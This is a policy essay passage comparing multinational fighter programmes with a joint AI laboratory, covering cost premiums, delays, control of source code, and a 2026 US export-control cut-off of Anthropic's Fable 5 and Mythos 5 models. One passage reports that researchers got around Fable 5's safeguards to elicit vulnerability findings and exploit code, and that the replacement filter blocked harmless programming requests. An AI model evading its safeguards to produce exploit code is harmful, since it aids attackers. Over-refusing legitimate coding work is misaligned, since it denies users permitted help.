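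Eurofighter's way of deciding would be far too expensive for joint AI development. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, the estimate for 2028 by Abecassis and colleagues, and lasts 90 days, each day costs about $73 million. A wait of 40 working days (56 calendar days), the Eurofighter governments' own target, would leave $4.1 billion worth of computing time unused. Laboratories would not accept this delay, and their engineers would go ahead without permission. The governments would then lose control without having chosen who should take it over.

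Experiments could settle some of the technical arguments. If French and Japanese researchers disagree about a model's design, they can train a small version of each and compare the results before committing to the large one. Fighter designers rarely have a test this cheap. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones. Financial risk can also prolong a dispute, as it did with the Eurofighter radar, where the argument continued for almost a year after the independent review because the loser would have had to bear such a risk. An AI partnership could agree at the outset that all members will share the cost of a failed run, whoever proposed the design.

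One person or a small team would still have to direct the run, and members would compete to supply its leader. Dassault fought hard for leadership partly because Europe designs a new fighter only every few decades, and a company that missed this chance might never get another. An AI laboratory starts a new model at least once a year, so the members could let a French researcher lead one model and a Japanese researcher the next, as long as most of the team stayed in place and kept what it had learned. Archambault recommends something similar for European defence, with many joint projects instead of one huge one, so that a company that loses out on one can expect to gain from another.

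## What joint development costs

Joint programmes lose money to disputes and duplicated work, but each partner can still pay less than it would alone. Suppose one country would spend D to develop a fighter by itself. When n partners develop it together, the total cost rises to pD, and if they split it equally, each pays pD/n. Each partner saves money as long as p is smaller than n. The extra total cost is called the collaboration premium, so a p of 1.5 means a premium of 50 per cent.

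If a fighter would cost one country €20 billion to develop alone, three partners splitting that cost equally would pay €6.7 billion each. If joint work raised the total by half, to €30 billion, each would pay €10 billion, still half the cost of going alone. Four partners would each pay €7.5 billion of the same €30 billion. The three partners would lose the whole saving only if joint work tripled the total.

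Whether the extra €10 billion is waste depends on the alternative. Three separate national fighters would cost €60 billion to develop, twice as much as the joint one. But if one country developed the fighter and the other two bought it, development would cost only €20 billion. Supporters of a single lead are making this second comparison.

Partners rarely pay equal shares. A partner saves money if its share of the joint cost is less than the cost of developing the jet alone. Britain paid for about a third of the Eurofighter's development, so it saved money unless the joint programme cost more than about three times as much as a British one would have. Spain, which paid 13 per cent, would have saved money even if the joint programme had cost seven times as much as a Spanish one.

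The formula also assumes that every country would have built the same aircraft alone. A country that would have settled for a simpler €10 billion fighter saves nothing by paying a quarter of the cost of a €40 billion one. A small air force would probably not build a fighter at all, so it should compare its share with the price of an American aircraft whose development the United States has largely paid for.

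### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb sets p equal to the square root of the number of partners. For the €20 billion fighter, the rule gives these results.

| Partners | p | Total cost | Each partner pays | Saving per partner from the latest arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | €20.0 billion | €20.0 billion | – |
| 2 | 1.41 | €28.3 billion | €14.1 billion | €5.9 billion |
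| 3 | 1.73 | €34.6 billion | €11.5 billion | €2.6 billion |
| 4 | 2.00 | €40.0 billion | €10.0 billion | €1.5 billion |
| 5 | 2.24 | €44.7 billion | €8.9 billion | €1.1 billion |

Under this rule, each new partner reduces the others' costs, but by less than the one before. The second partner saves the first almost €6 billion. The fifth saves the other four about €1 billion each, but they must consult one more government for the next forty years.

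The rule's origin is obscure, but it appears to have begun as a working assumption in industry and defence ministries that economists later adopted. They include the British economist Keith Hartley, who has studied joint arms programmes for decades. His *Collaboration and European Defence Industrial Policy* (2008) described the EU as an inefficient market for defence equipment and used the Typhoon as a case study of collaboration.

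The square-root rule is a case of the more general rule p = n^k, where k lies between 0 and 1. It sets k at 0.5, though no theory requires that value. If k is 0 there is no premium, and if k is 1 the premium cancels the whole saving. For four partners, a k of 0.25 makes the joint programme 1.4 times as expensive as a national one, and a k of 0.75 makes it 2.8 times as expensive. Estimators have almost no way of choosing between these values, because nobody develops the same fighter both alone and with partners.

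### Joint and national programmes compared

Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested the common belief that programmes become inefficient once they have more than two partners. Data problems made this hard. They measured efficiency by development time, ran a regression on a small sample of programmes, and compared Airbus with Boeing. They found no evidence that having more partners lengthened development.

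This counts against the idea that every new partner adds a predictable delay. It is only weak evidence about the square-root rule, which concerns cost, because partners can keep to a schedule by spending more. A small sample could also hide a real effect. If one programme produces a simple trainer and another a stealth fighter, the difference between the aircraft may easily outweigh a year lost to negotiations. Airbus is also an imperfect comparison, because it doesn't need several defence ministries to agree on equipment such as radar.

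A 1999 review by the consultancy McKinsey found that transnational projects had 30 per cent higher cost overruns and 30 per cent greater delays than comparable national ones, according to the Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation*. The Atlantic Council adds that performance has not improved since and that "essentially every academic study" has found substantial inefficiencies. Hartley and Braddon's result is at least a partial exception.

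The McKinsey figure compares cost overruns, not total costs. If a national project with a budget of €10 billion ends up costing €15 billion, a joint project with the same budget and a 30 per cent higher overrun would cost €16.5 billion, or 10 per cent more. The size of an overrun also depends on the first estimate. Officials who expect trouble with their partners may ask for a larger budget at the start, in which case the joint project costs more without overrunning. Or they may ask for too little so that several parliaments will approve the project.

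Selection also complicates any such comparison. A study of completed aircraft leaves out FCAS, which took nine years and produced no fighter, and the national fighters that governments never started because they couldn't afford them. Governments also tend to share their most ambitious projects, which might have run late even if one country had built them alone. The evidence is compatible with a premium of 10 per cent or 100 per cent for four partners. If they split the bill equally, each would still save most of what it would have spent alone at the lower premium, and half at the higher.

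### Britain's bill for the Typhoon

The best public accounts of a joint fighter are British. In 1987 the government approved £3.2 billion for Britain's part in developing the Typhoon. By 2010 the forecast had reached £6.7 billion, according to the National Audit Office, the country's public auditor. Production was still expected to cost the £13.5 billion approved in 1996, but for 160 aircraft instead of 232. Development and production together came to £126 million per aircraft, 75 per cent more than the original £72 million. The auditors don't give a price year for these sums, so inflation may account for part of the rise.

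The Ministry of Defence quoted a unit cost of £73 million. The Public Accounts Committee (2011), which examines government spending for the House of Commons, objected that this covered production alone, leaving out development and the cost of capital, a charge for the public money tied up in the project.

Cutting the order from 232 Typhoons to 160 raised each aircraft's share of the £6.7 billion development cost from £29 million to £42 million, without any increase in development spending. This can happen just as easily in a national programme.

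The auditors divided the £3.5 billion by which the project exceeded its budget into three parts.

| Cause | Extra cost |
| --- | --- |
| Inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and difficult technology | £2.2 billion |
| Mainly cost of capital, because of delays | about £1 billion |
| Changes to equipment, weapons and sensors as military needs changed | £332 million |

The office could not divide the £2.2 billion any further among its causes because they were too closely linked. For example, a difficult flight-control computer costs more if firms in several countries have to write parts of its software, and managers then have more to disagree about. The office did divide the delay, and attributed 22 of the 54 months to collaboration.

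If collaboration caused all of the £2.2 billion, it raised the cost of Britain's aircraft by about 12 per cent. The true premium could be larger, because the approved budgets were already for a four-country aircraft with four assembly lines. But the budgets were also too low for reasons unrelated to the partners. The auditors' consultants found that the Typhoon cost about as much to produce as comparable aircraft, and that the ministry's original estimate had been too optimistic.

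Britain's Typhoon maintenance allows a more direct comparison of national and joint contracts. Britain had national contracts with BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce for aircraft and engine maintenance, and joint contracts with the other three countries for spare parts and equipment repairs. The national contracts largely met their targets. Under the joint repair contract, nearly half of the items Britain sent in didn't qualify for a guaranteed repair time, and only 71 per cent of those that did came back on time. The air force took parts from some Typhoons to keep others flying. In 2009–10 it fell 13 per cent short of the flying hours it needed, and in 2010 it temporarily grounded five pilots.

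These contracts covered different jobs, so the comparison isn't perfect. RUSI's *House of Commons Report reignites concerns over Typhoon Project* also cites a shortage of money as a cause, because the ministry took funds from the support budget when development and production became more expensive. Still, the contracts involved the same ministry, aircraft and period, and the ministry did better when it could negotiate alone with one company.

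Delay also added costs outside the programme. When the auditors examined the Eurofighter in 1995, it was three years late and its development was £662 million over budget. The Independent reported that the air force would have to spend a further £104 million to keep its old Jaguars and Tornados in service until the new aircraft arrived.

Development made up less than a fifth of the £37 billion that Britain expected to spend on the Typhoon by 2030, a total that included upgrades, fuel and crews. If sharing halved Britain's development costs, it spent £6.7 billion less than if it had developed the aircraft alone. But slow joint decisions about upgrades and spare parts could use up that saving over the aircraft's life.

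### Programmes with one government in charge

The F-35 has had serious cost and schedule problems even though its partners cannot block most decisions. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes "years of cost growth and schedule delays" in Block 4, the main software and hardware upgrade. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, according to Forecast International's summary of the GAO audit, *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025).

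Keeping the aircraft flying has also become harder. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reports that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44 per cent of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021, and all of them 25 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent. Support costs rose over the same period. US Air Force officials attributed part of the latest fall to scarce parts, corrosion and late software that left new jets unable to do their jobs, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). A supply chain spread over many countries may have made parts scarcer, but late software and corrosion have little to do with how the partners share decisions.

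The $2 trillion often quoted as the cost of the F-35 covers operating and maintaining 2,470 American aircraft over a 77-year life, plus the Block 4 and engine improvements, according to GAO. It is not comparable to the development cost of a European fighter.

As a partner in the F-35 programme, Britain contributed about $2 billion to the aircraft's development. That is only 2 or 3 per cent of the £57 billion its defence ministry now expects to spend on buying and supporting 138 aircraft until 2069. The ministry had not fully validated the £57 billion figure, and the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) put the whole-life cost at £71 billion by including wider costs. Britain avoided most of the development cost by joining the US-led programme, but it could not avoid the aircraft's later problems. In 2024 the British fleet reached about half the ministry's target for aircraft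 able to fly at least one type of mission, and about a third of its target for aircraft able to fly all of them.

A government can also raise costs by slowing a project down. In 2008 Britain decided to delay two new aircraft carriers that it was building as a national project. The National Audit Office (2010) attributed £650 million of that year's cost increase to the decision. The companies had to pay their engineers and keep their yards open for longer. On a joint fighter, a partner that delays the project for budget reasons can impose part of the extra cost on the others.

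The F-35, the carriers and the Typhoon all ran into some of the same difficulties, so not all of the Typhoon's overrun should count as a cost of collaboration. The joint programme mostly added time, first the 22 months and then the slow agreements on upgrades. This explanation fits the British evidence better than a simple doubling of cost, but the evidence doesn't rule out a doubling.

### What GCAP is expected to cost

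The three GCAP governments have published figures that cover different things.

| Country | Amount | Basis | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | €18.6 billion | 2025 prices | Italy's share of preliminary design and full development, without production |
| UK | £8.6 billion | Budget for four years | Design and development in those years |
| Japan | ¥160.2 billion | Contracts planned for fiscal 2026 | One year's development work |

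Italy's estimate is the most informative and caused the most alarm. In 2021 the defence ministry expected to pay €6 billion for the first two phases, in that year's prices. In January 2026 it tripled the figure. The parliamentary briefing on the request, *Programma pluriennale di A/R n. SMD 40/2025* (Camera dei deputati, 2026), repeats the ministry's explanation that design, testing and maturing the technology had become more expensive. The ministry also had to change its spending plans to match the British and Japanese contributions.

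Because of the last reason, the tripling exaggerates the growth in the aircraft's cost. In 2021 Italy's partners were Britain and Sweden, and it had not yet committed to an equal third. Molinelli (2026) points out in *From Italy, an insight into the costs of the ambitious GCAP* that Italy demanded an equal say, so it had to accept an equal share of the bill. If, for illustration, the €6 billion had represented a fifth of the development cost, a third would have been €10 billion, and 20 per cent inflation would have raised that to €12 billion. The remaining €6.6 billion would be real growth of more than 50 per cent.

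In a statement quoted in Defense News' *Italy faces GCAP warplane price tag topping $21 billion* (2026), opposition politicians from the Five Star party called GCAP the most expensive programme in Italian military history and compared it with the F-35, on which Italy spent €18 billion for 90 aircraft. GCAP compares even worse than they suggested, since its €18.6 billion doesn't buy any production aircraft. But Italy paid only 3 per cent of the F-35's expected development cost and received a design that it cannot freely change. Much of the difference pays for Italy's own engineers to design the aircraft and its own air force to decide what goes into it.

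Italy has not yet approved all its funding for the programme. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee gave final approval to €8.77 billion, to be spent by 2037 (Free Malaysia Today, *Italy’s parliament approves €8.8bil for GCAP jet fighter programme*, 2026). With the €2 billion approved in 2021, that leaves €7.8 billion for later decrees. The new decree also schedules only €331 million for 2026 and 2027 together, while a third of the joint contract that runs to the end of 2027 is about €1.8 billion. Italy will presumably need other funds, and Molinelli expects some to come from the budget for economic development, as in earlier Italian arms programmes.

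Britain's £8.6 billion pays for design and development, according to Jennings (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*. A senior official in Tokyo said the sum was at the level deemed necessary, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.K., Italy Extend Fighter Project Contract* (2026). How much Britain has already spent is less clear. In March 2026 Pollard told Parliament that it had spent over £2 billion, including more than £800 million on concepts and design. In July the UK government's *£708 million to accelerate UK next generation air combat technology* (2026) said Britain had invested more than £5 billion since 2018. The two figures probably cover different things, since the larger one refers to the whole British combat-air programme.

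*Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, gives only an annual amount, ¥160.2 billion on a "contract basis". This is the value of the contracts the ministry plans to sign that year, even if it pays for them later. Multiplying it by the number of years left to 2035 would not give a reliable total, because development spending normally rises as engineers move from drawings to test aircraft.

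Molinelli estimates the total by assuming that all three partners will pay the €18.6 billion that Italy expects to pay, and concludes that development may cost more than €60 billion, or £50 billion. Three times Italy's figure is €55.8 billion, so Molinelli rounds up generously. Molinelli compares the estimate with what the United States spent on developing the F-35, but inflation distorts the comparison, and the F-35 money paid for three versions of the aircraft. A British figure of £72 billion from 2021 was for the total cost of the programme and is badly out of date.

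If the €55.8 billion is about right and the square-root rule holds, one country could have developed the aircraft for €32 billion. Each partner would save about €13.6 billion compared with working alone. A fourth equal partner, such as Germany, would reduce each founder's bill by 13 per cent, or €2.5 billion. The founders would save less if Germany joined after they had paid for much of the design, unless it also contributed to that earlier work. If Germany asked for design changes, these could cost the founders more than they saved by admitting it.

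Delays may also add to the partners' costs, because older aircraft have to be kept in service longer, as happened with the Jaguars and Tornados. The UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract* repeats the 2035 target. But according to UK Defence Journal, Britain's defence plan allows for the new fighter to arrive in the second half of the 2030s and funds Typhoon upgrades into the 2040s to cover the gap.

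### Cost and delay in an AI laboratory

A joint AI laboratory would probably have a lower premium than a fighter programme, because so much of its money goes on chips and electricity. Four countries pay no more per chip than one does, and might get a discount for a large order. The premium would come mainly from staff, duplicated sites and management. Suppose one country could build a model for €6 billion, of which €4 billion is for computing. If four partners together spend 10 per cent more on computing and twice as much on everything else, the total is €8.4 billion, so p is 1.4. Each partner pays €2.1 billion, about a third of what it would pay alone.

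Delay changes this result much more for a frontier AI model than for a fighter. Collaboration delayed the Typhoon by 22 months, about 7 per cent of the 27 years that Britain then planned to fly it. A frontier model might be useful for 12 months before a better one replaces it, so a partnership that delivered it 22 months late would have paid for an obsolete model.

The formula can include delay. Let L be the number of months a model would be useful if released on time, and d the number of months joint work delays it. The partners get L − d useful months, so each pays less per useful month than it would alone only if p/n is smaller than 1 − d/L. In the example, p/n is 0.35 and L is 12, so the advantage disappears when the delay reaches 7.8 months.

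| Project | Each country pays | Useful months | Cost per useful month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One country | €6.0 billion | 12 | €500 million |
| Four partners, no delay | €2.1 billion | 12 | €175 million |
| Four partners, six months late | €2.1 billion | 6 | €350 million |
| Four partners, eight months late | €2.1 billion | 4 | €525 million |

A real model would lose its value gradually, and a government might still use an old one as a reserve in case it lost access to American models. But the first months are likely to be the most valuable, so delay is probably worse than the table suggests. For a middle power that could not build a frontier model alone, the first row should instead show the price of renting one, which may be far lower.

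Whether the delay happens once or with every model also matters. If the partners spend six months negotiating a treaty, they start six months late but can then work at full speed. If each new model needs the approval of several parliaments, they lose time on every one, and their chips sit idle while they wait.

A partnership should therefore be willing to pay a higher premium to save time. If the four partners raised their combined spending from €8.4 billion to €12 billion and cut the delay from six months to two, each would pay €3 billion for ten useful months, or €300 million a month instead of €350 million. They could use the extra money to train two competing designs at once instead of waiting for their governments to agree on one.

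## Who controls the code and the upgrades

Paying for a fighter does not always give a country the right to change it. In 1988 Japan agreed to fund all development of the FS-X, a fighter based on the American F-16 and later renamed the F-2. The United States withheld the software that kept the F-16 stable in flight. Partners in the F-35 had a similar argument with Washington two decades later. In June 2026, foreign users of an American AI model lost access to it on the day of a government order.

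### Japan writes its own flight software

Japan had wanted to build a fighter by itself. In 1985 its defence research institute announced that the country could build one, except for the engine, for about $1 billion. American officials persuaded Japan to modify the American F-16 instead. Under the terms described in GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990), Japan led the programme, American companies received 40 per cent of the development work, and the United States got free use of any technology that Japan derived from the F-16.

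The F-16 is unstable by design, so a computer has to keep adjusting its control surfaces. Programmers write the computer's instructions as source code, which people can read. Software then translates this into object code, which the computer can run but which reveals little about the programmers' methods. The United States offered Japan only the object code. General Dynamics, which made the F-16, would write the program in America while a few Japanese engineers watched. Japan could have flown the aircraft with this software, but if it had later hung a heavier missile under the wing and upset the aircraft's balance, it would have had to ask General Dynamics for a new version.

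The Americans were a little more generous with the computer that aims the weapons, releasing its source code after removing the sensitive parts. Pentagon officials said this gave Japan the "know what" but not the "know why", the kind of knowledge Airbus later wanted from Dassault.

Japan decided to write the flight-control software itself. By the mid-1990s, American officials considered the software the only serious technical obstacle to a first flight, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995). The flight was about two years late by then, partly because of a political review in Washington and a contract dispute. In 1993 the US Air Force offered to test the software on its own aircraft, and Japanese officials reportedly replied that they didn't need help. The first prototype flew in 1995, and the Japanese cabinet approved production of 130 aircraft the same year (GAO's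 *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft*).

Independence was expensive. GAO's 1990 report put the cost of each FS-X at about $61 million, compared with $28.6 million for the most advanced F-16. In return, Japanese engineers learned how to make an aircraft's systems work together, and GAO expected Japan to depend less on American suppliers. RAND's *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment* concluded that the US government had underestimated Japan's abilities and failed to control how the aircraft developed. But Japan could respond to the refusal this way only because it already had capable companies. It still bought American engines, and the United States would not release technical data on their most sensitive parts.

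### Britain and the F-35's source code

Britain, the largest foreign contributor to the F-35, wanted to be able to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American help, which it called operational sovereignty. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee questioned whether Britain should stay in the programme without firm assurances. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) recounts the dispute that followed.

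In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British procurement minister, and Australian officials told the US Congress that they would not sign up for production without the necessary technology (FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*). In May President George Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair seemed to settle the matter by promising Britain "the ability to successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty*. Officials signed a statement of principles in July and planned to add classified annexes on individual technologies.

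The Defence Committee was still not satisfied in December. FlightGlobal reported that it wanted the ministry to put most of its effort into a "Plan B" aircraft if the assurances did not arrive by the end of the year, although Britain had already spent £560 million on the F-35. On 12 December Drayson signed the production agreement and said he had received "the necessary assurances".

Three years later Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. "That includes everybody," he said, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. The code was then about eight million lines long (The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009)). An American facility would write the upgrades and send them to every operator. Britain's defence ministry answered that it had the data it needed so far and was confident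 of getting the rest.

The United States could argue that it had kept its promise, provided the facility made every change Britain asked for. But Britain now had to ask for those changes, which it had spent several years trying to avoid. The defence journalist Bill Sweetman writes that Britain had also requested its own laboratory for reprogramming the aircraft. In his account, the United States finally refused in 2009 because it judged that the partners were by then committed. If so, Britain lost leverage when it signed, much as Norway would have if it had committed to production before getting its promises of work. Leaving had also become more awkward diplomatically. A congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) said that Britain would jeopardise its special relationship with the United States if it snubbed the F-35 over the source code.

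The ban on sharing source code also applied to Israel, but Israel is the only operator that has negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* adds that Israel still has to get spare parts from abroad. The arrangement suggests that a country can add its own software without seeing all the original code, and that the stricter terms for other partners were partly a political choice, since the aircraft is basically the same.

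### What an F-35 squadron needs from the United States

Suppose Danish F-35s have to fly near a modern air-defence system. Before take-off, ground crews load mission data files, which the aircraft uses to recognise the radars and other threats in that region. The planning system combines these files with data on the F-35's stealth to calculate the route where the enemy is least likely to detect the aircraft. If the enemy has since changed its radar signals, the aircraft may fail to recognise them, and the recommended route may be wrong.

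A US Air Force unit programs and tests these files for Denmark and ten other countries, including Britain, Japan and Israel. The countries pay the entire cost, but US policy forbids them from running independent tests outside the continental United States.

The files reach the aircraft through a computer network called ALIS, which the Americans are gradually replacing with ODIN. ALIS also tracks maintenance and orders parts. After a flight, it collects the aircraft's sensor recordings, which analysts can use to improve the next set of files. Some countries use digital barriers to keep some of their data out of the shared system.

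Other needs are less frequent. If Danish pilots find a software fault, they can report it, but they have to wait for an American release to fix it. The latest upgrade package is years late, so the wait can be long. A broken electronics box may have to go to a designated workshop abroad, because the manufacturer has sealed it for export-control reasons and nobody in Denmark knows how to repair it. Spare parts circulate among the countries that fly the F-35, so the Danes can't simply build up their own supply chain.

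Adding new weapons is also difficult. Denmark could buy a European missile that physically fits the F-35, but somebody would have to change the software that tells the aircraft how to carry, aim and release it. In Reuters' *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code*, aerospace analyst Joel Johnson called source code "kind of the holy grail" for this work. The manufacturer may also have a commercial interest in which missile is added first. When the United States announced its reprogramming facility, Defense Industry Daily noted that nobody had explained whether Lockheed Martin could delay upgrades that helped competing products.

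### The kill-switch rumour

These dependencies became front-page news in Europe in March 2025, after the United States abruptly stopped military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Newspapers in several countries asked whether the F-35 contained a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable it remotely. The head of Belgium's armed forces, General Frederik Vansina, said there was no sign of one and that the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence department said nobody could block its jets from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch" (Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies had by then said publicly that they were rethinking their fighter purchases.

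The denials are probably true, and TWZ found no evidence against them, but they are narrow. When TWZ asked how the United States could disconnect a country from the programme, the F-35 office replied only that its agreements gave all operators what they needed. A country that lost American support could still fly its jets the next morning, but its mission data would age, it would get no software fixes, and it would have to strip parts from some aircraft to repair others. If a fleet of 40 lost 5 per cent of its usable aircraft each month (an illustrative rate), it would have 29 left after six months and 22 after a year. The old data could become dangerous to rely on sooner, depending on how quickly the enemy changed its defences.

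Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, accepts that the dependency is real but thinks people exaggerate the F-35's part in it. He argues that mission data "isn't your main problem" if a country also gets its satellite communications, intelligence and missiles from the United States. He is right that replacing the F-35 would not make such a country independent. He estimates that a credible British alternative would take a decade and vast investment.

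A cut-off would hurt the United States as well. TWZ points out that deliberately grounding a customer's jets through the network would break contracts and could endanger the rest of the fleet. British and American industry also depend on each other; BAE Systems, for example, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26 per cent in Britain. These risks make a cut-off unlikely in an ordinary quarrel, but they would matter less to an American president who thought an ally was about to drag the United States into a war.

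### Eurofighter's radars and GCAP's promise

No single government can cut off a Eurofighter partner in this way. Companies in all four countries make essential parts of the aircraft, so a government that withheld its companies' contribution would risk losing the others'. A partner can also pay for equipment the others don't want, as Britain did with its first ground-attack upgrade.

The partners have now chosen different radars as well. Britain is paying for one that can also jam enemy radars, from Leonardo's site in Edinburgh, which once belonged to Ferranti. Germany and Spain chose another version, led by Germany's Hensoldt and Spain's Indra. Each government gets more of what its air force and industry want, but the partners lose some of the savings from a common aircraft. The two radars need separate software, tests and spare parts, and a weapon that works with one may need more work before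 it can use the other.

To change the common aircraft, a Eurofighter partner needs three other governments to agree, whereas an F-35 partner needs help from Washington. Britain can therefore be more certain of eventually upgrading its Typhoons than its F-35s, but it may wait years for either.

The GCAP partners have promised one another freedom of modification to avoid both problems, and engineers have to design the aircraft to allow it. According to Airforce Technology, BAE Systems told the House of Commons Defence Committee that GCAP's software would depend less on particular hardware than the software in earlier fighters. James Heappey, then Britain's armed forces minister, said in 2023 that designers should tightly integrate the systems critical to flight safety and make everything else easy to replace. Japan could then install a new computer for planning attacks without touching the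 software that keeps the aircraft stable.

The aircraft doesn't exist yet, so nobody has tested the promised right to change it. If Japan adds a heavy missile and Edgewing, the design authority, considers the aircraft unsafe, somebody has to decide whether Japan may fly it anyway and who is liable if it crashes. The right is also of little use to a country without the source code, test results and trained engineers, so the partners must agree on how much of these each country will have. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, publicly accused Britain of failing to share its technology fully.

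American components could make a jet subject to American export rules, as the Gripen's engine does. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that European companies had begun to design such components out of their products by 2009. GCAP's designers can do the same, but replacing a proven part with a new one may take time they need to meet the 2035 date.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users of AI far faster than it could ground an F-35. On 9 June the American company Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according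 to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

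This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The firm warned that the order could also apply to people who had never visited Anthropic's website. For example, if a bank's internal software automatically sent its programmers' questions to Fable 5, the bank had to make sure that no foreign employee was using it.

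The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. In its own tests, several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China would use the technique to reach Mythos, but these reports rest on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

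Allied politicians reacted over the weekend. Al Carns, until recently Britain's armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been trying out the model and British researchers had been studying it. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that countries can be cut off from infrastructure that others control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

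American companies also looked for substitutes, and some rushed to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers whose model weights they could run themselves. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the order because it was hampering defenders.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme were still waiting for Anthropic and the government to agree on wider access. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on future model releases. In a letter, the commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed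 (Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Fable 5 returned to users with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model. Some of a German software company's routine work might therefore have gone to a weaker model because of a negotiation in which Germany had no part.

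The F-35 needs new data and software for as long as it flies, so it differs less from a service like Fable 5 than Chicago Policy Review suggests when it describes a fighter as largely fixed once delivered. The clearer difference is that an F-35 operator would have months to negotiate, buy parts or change its plans, while Fable 5's users had no warning.

The suspension was short partly because it hurt so many Americans. Their companies and security experts lobbied for the model's return, and Anthropic was losing business at home. If AI companies learn to verify their users' nationality, a future order could shut out only foreigners, and the government would face less domestic pressure to lift it.

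### Four levels of control over a model

How well a country could withstand such an order depends on what it holds. With remote access, its users send questions over the internet to a data centre that the developer controls. They can write instructions for the model and connect it to their own software. The developer can change the model, slow it down or stop it, and may keep users' questions. Anthropic, for instance, stores Fable users' data for 30 days to detect attacks. After a cut-off, the country keeps the documents and programs the model has already produced but can no longer use the model.

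A hosted copy runs somewhere else, such as another company's data centre. Many businesses used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but they still lost access in June and got it back after Anthropic had restored its own service (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). Those hosts are all American companies, but a copy in Norway might not be much safer. The developer can encrypt the weights and send the key only to approved machines each time they start. If it stopped sending the key, Norway would still have the computers and the encrypted weights but couldn't run the model. Norway would do better if a Norwegian company ran the copy and held the key, although the company might have to break its contract, or American law, to keep the model running.

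A country that holds the weights, unencrypted and on its own computers, can keep using the model for as long as it likes. It could run a small service in an emergency with few machines, because a model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of two large AI servers, though serving millions of users would take thousands of chips. The country can also train the model further and build its own filters.

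Weights are as hard to read as the object code that the Americans offered Japan, but they are much easier to adapt. An engineer has to understand a fighter's flight software to change it safely, whereas a researcher can change a model by training it on a few thousand new examples without knowing what each weight does. But retraining doesn't show what caused a fault in the original model. Suppose a health service finds that its model gives dangerous advice about a certain drug. It can train the model to answer correctly and test the result, but without the original training data it can't tell whether the error came from one bad document or from a fault that affects hundreds of other drugs.

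To build a successor when the model falls behind, the country also needs the training code, the data and people who have used them. Staff are the hardest to replace, because the code records the settings the researchers chose but few of their failed attempts and little of their judgement about when to stop a training run that seems to be going wrong. American officials made a similar point about the FS-X when they told GAO that engineers learn to combine an aircraft's systems only through "the school of hard knocks". The country would also need enough chips, most of which come from American companies.

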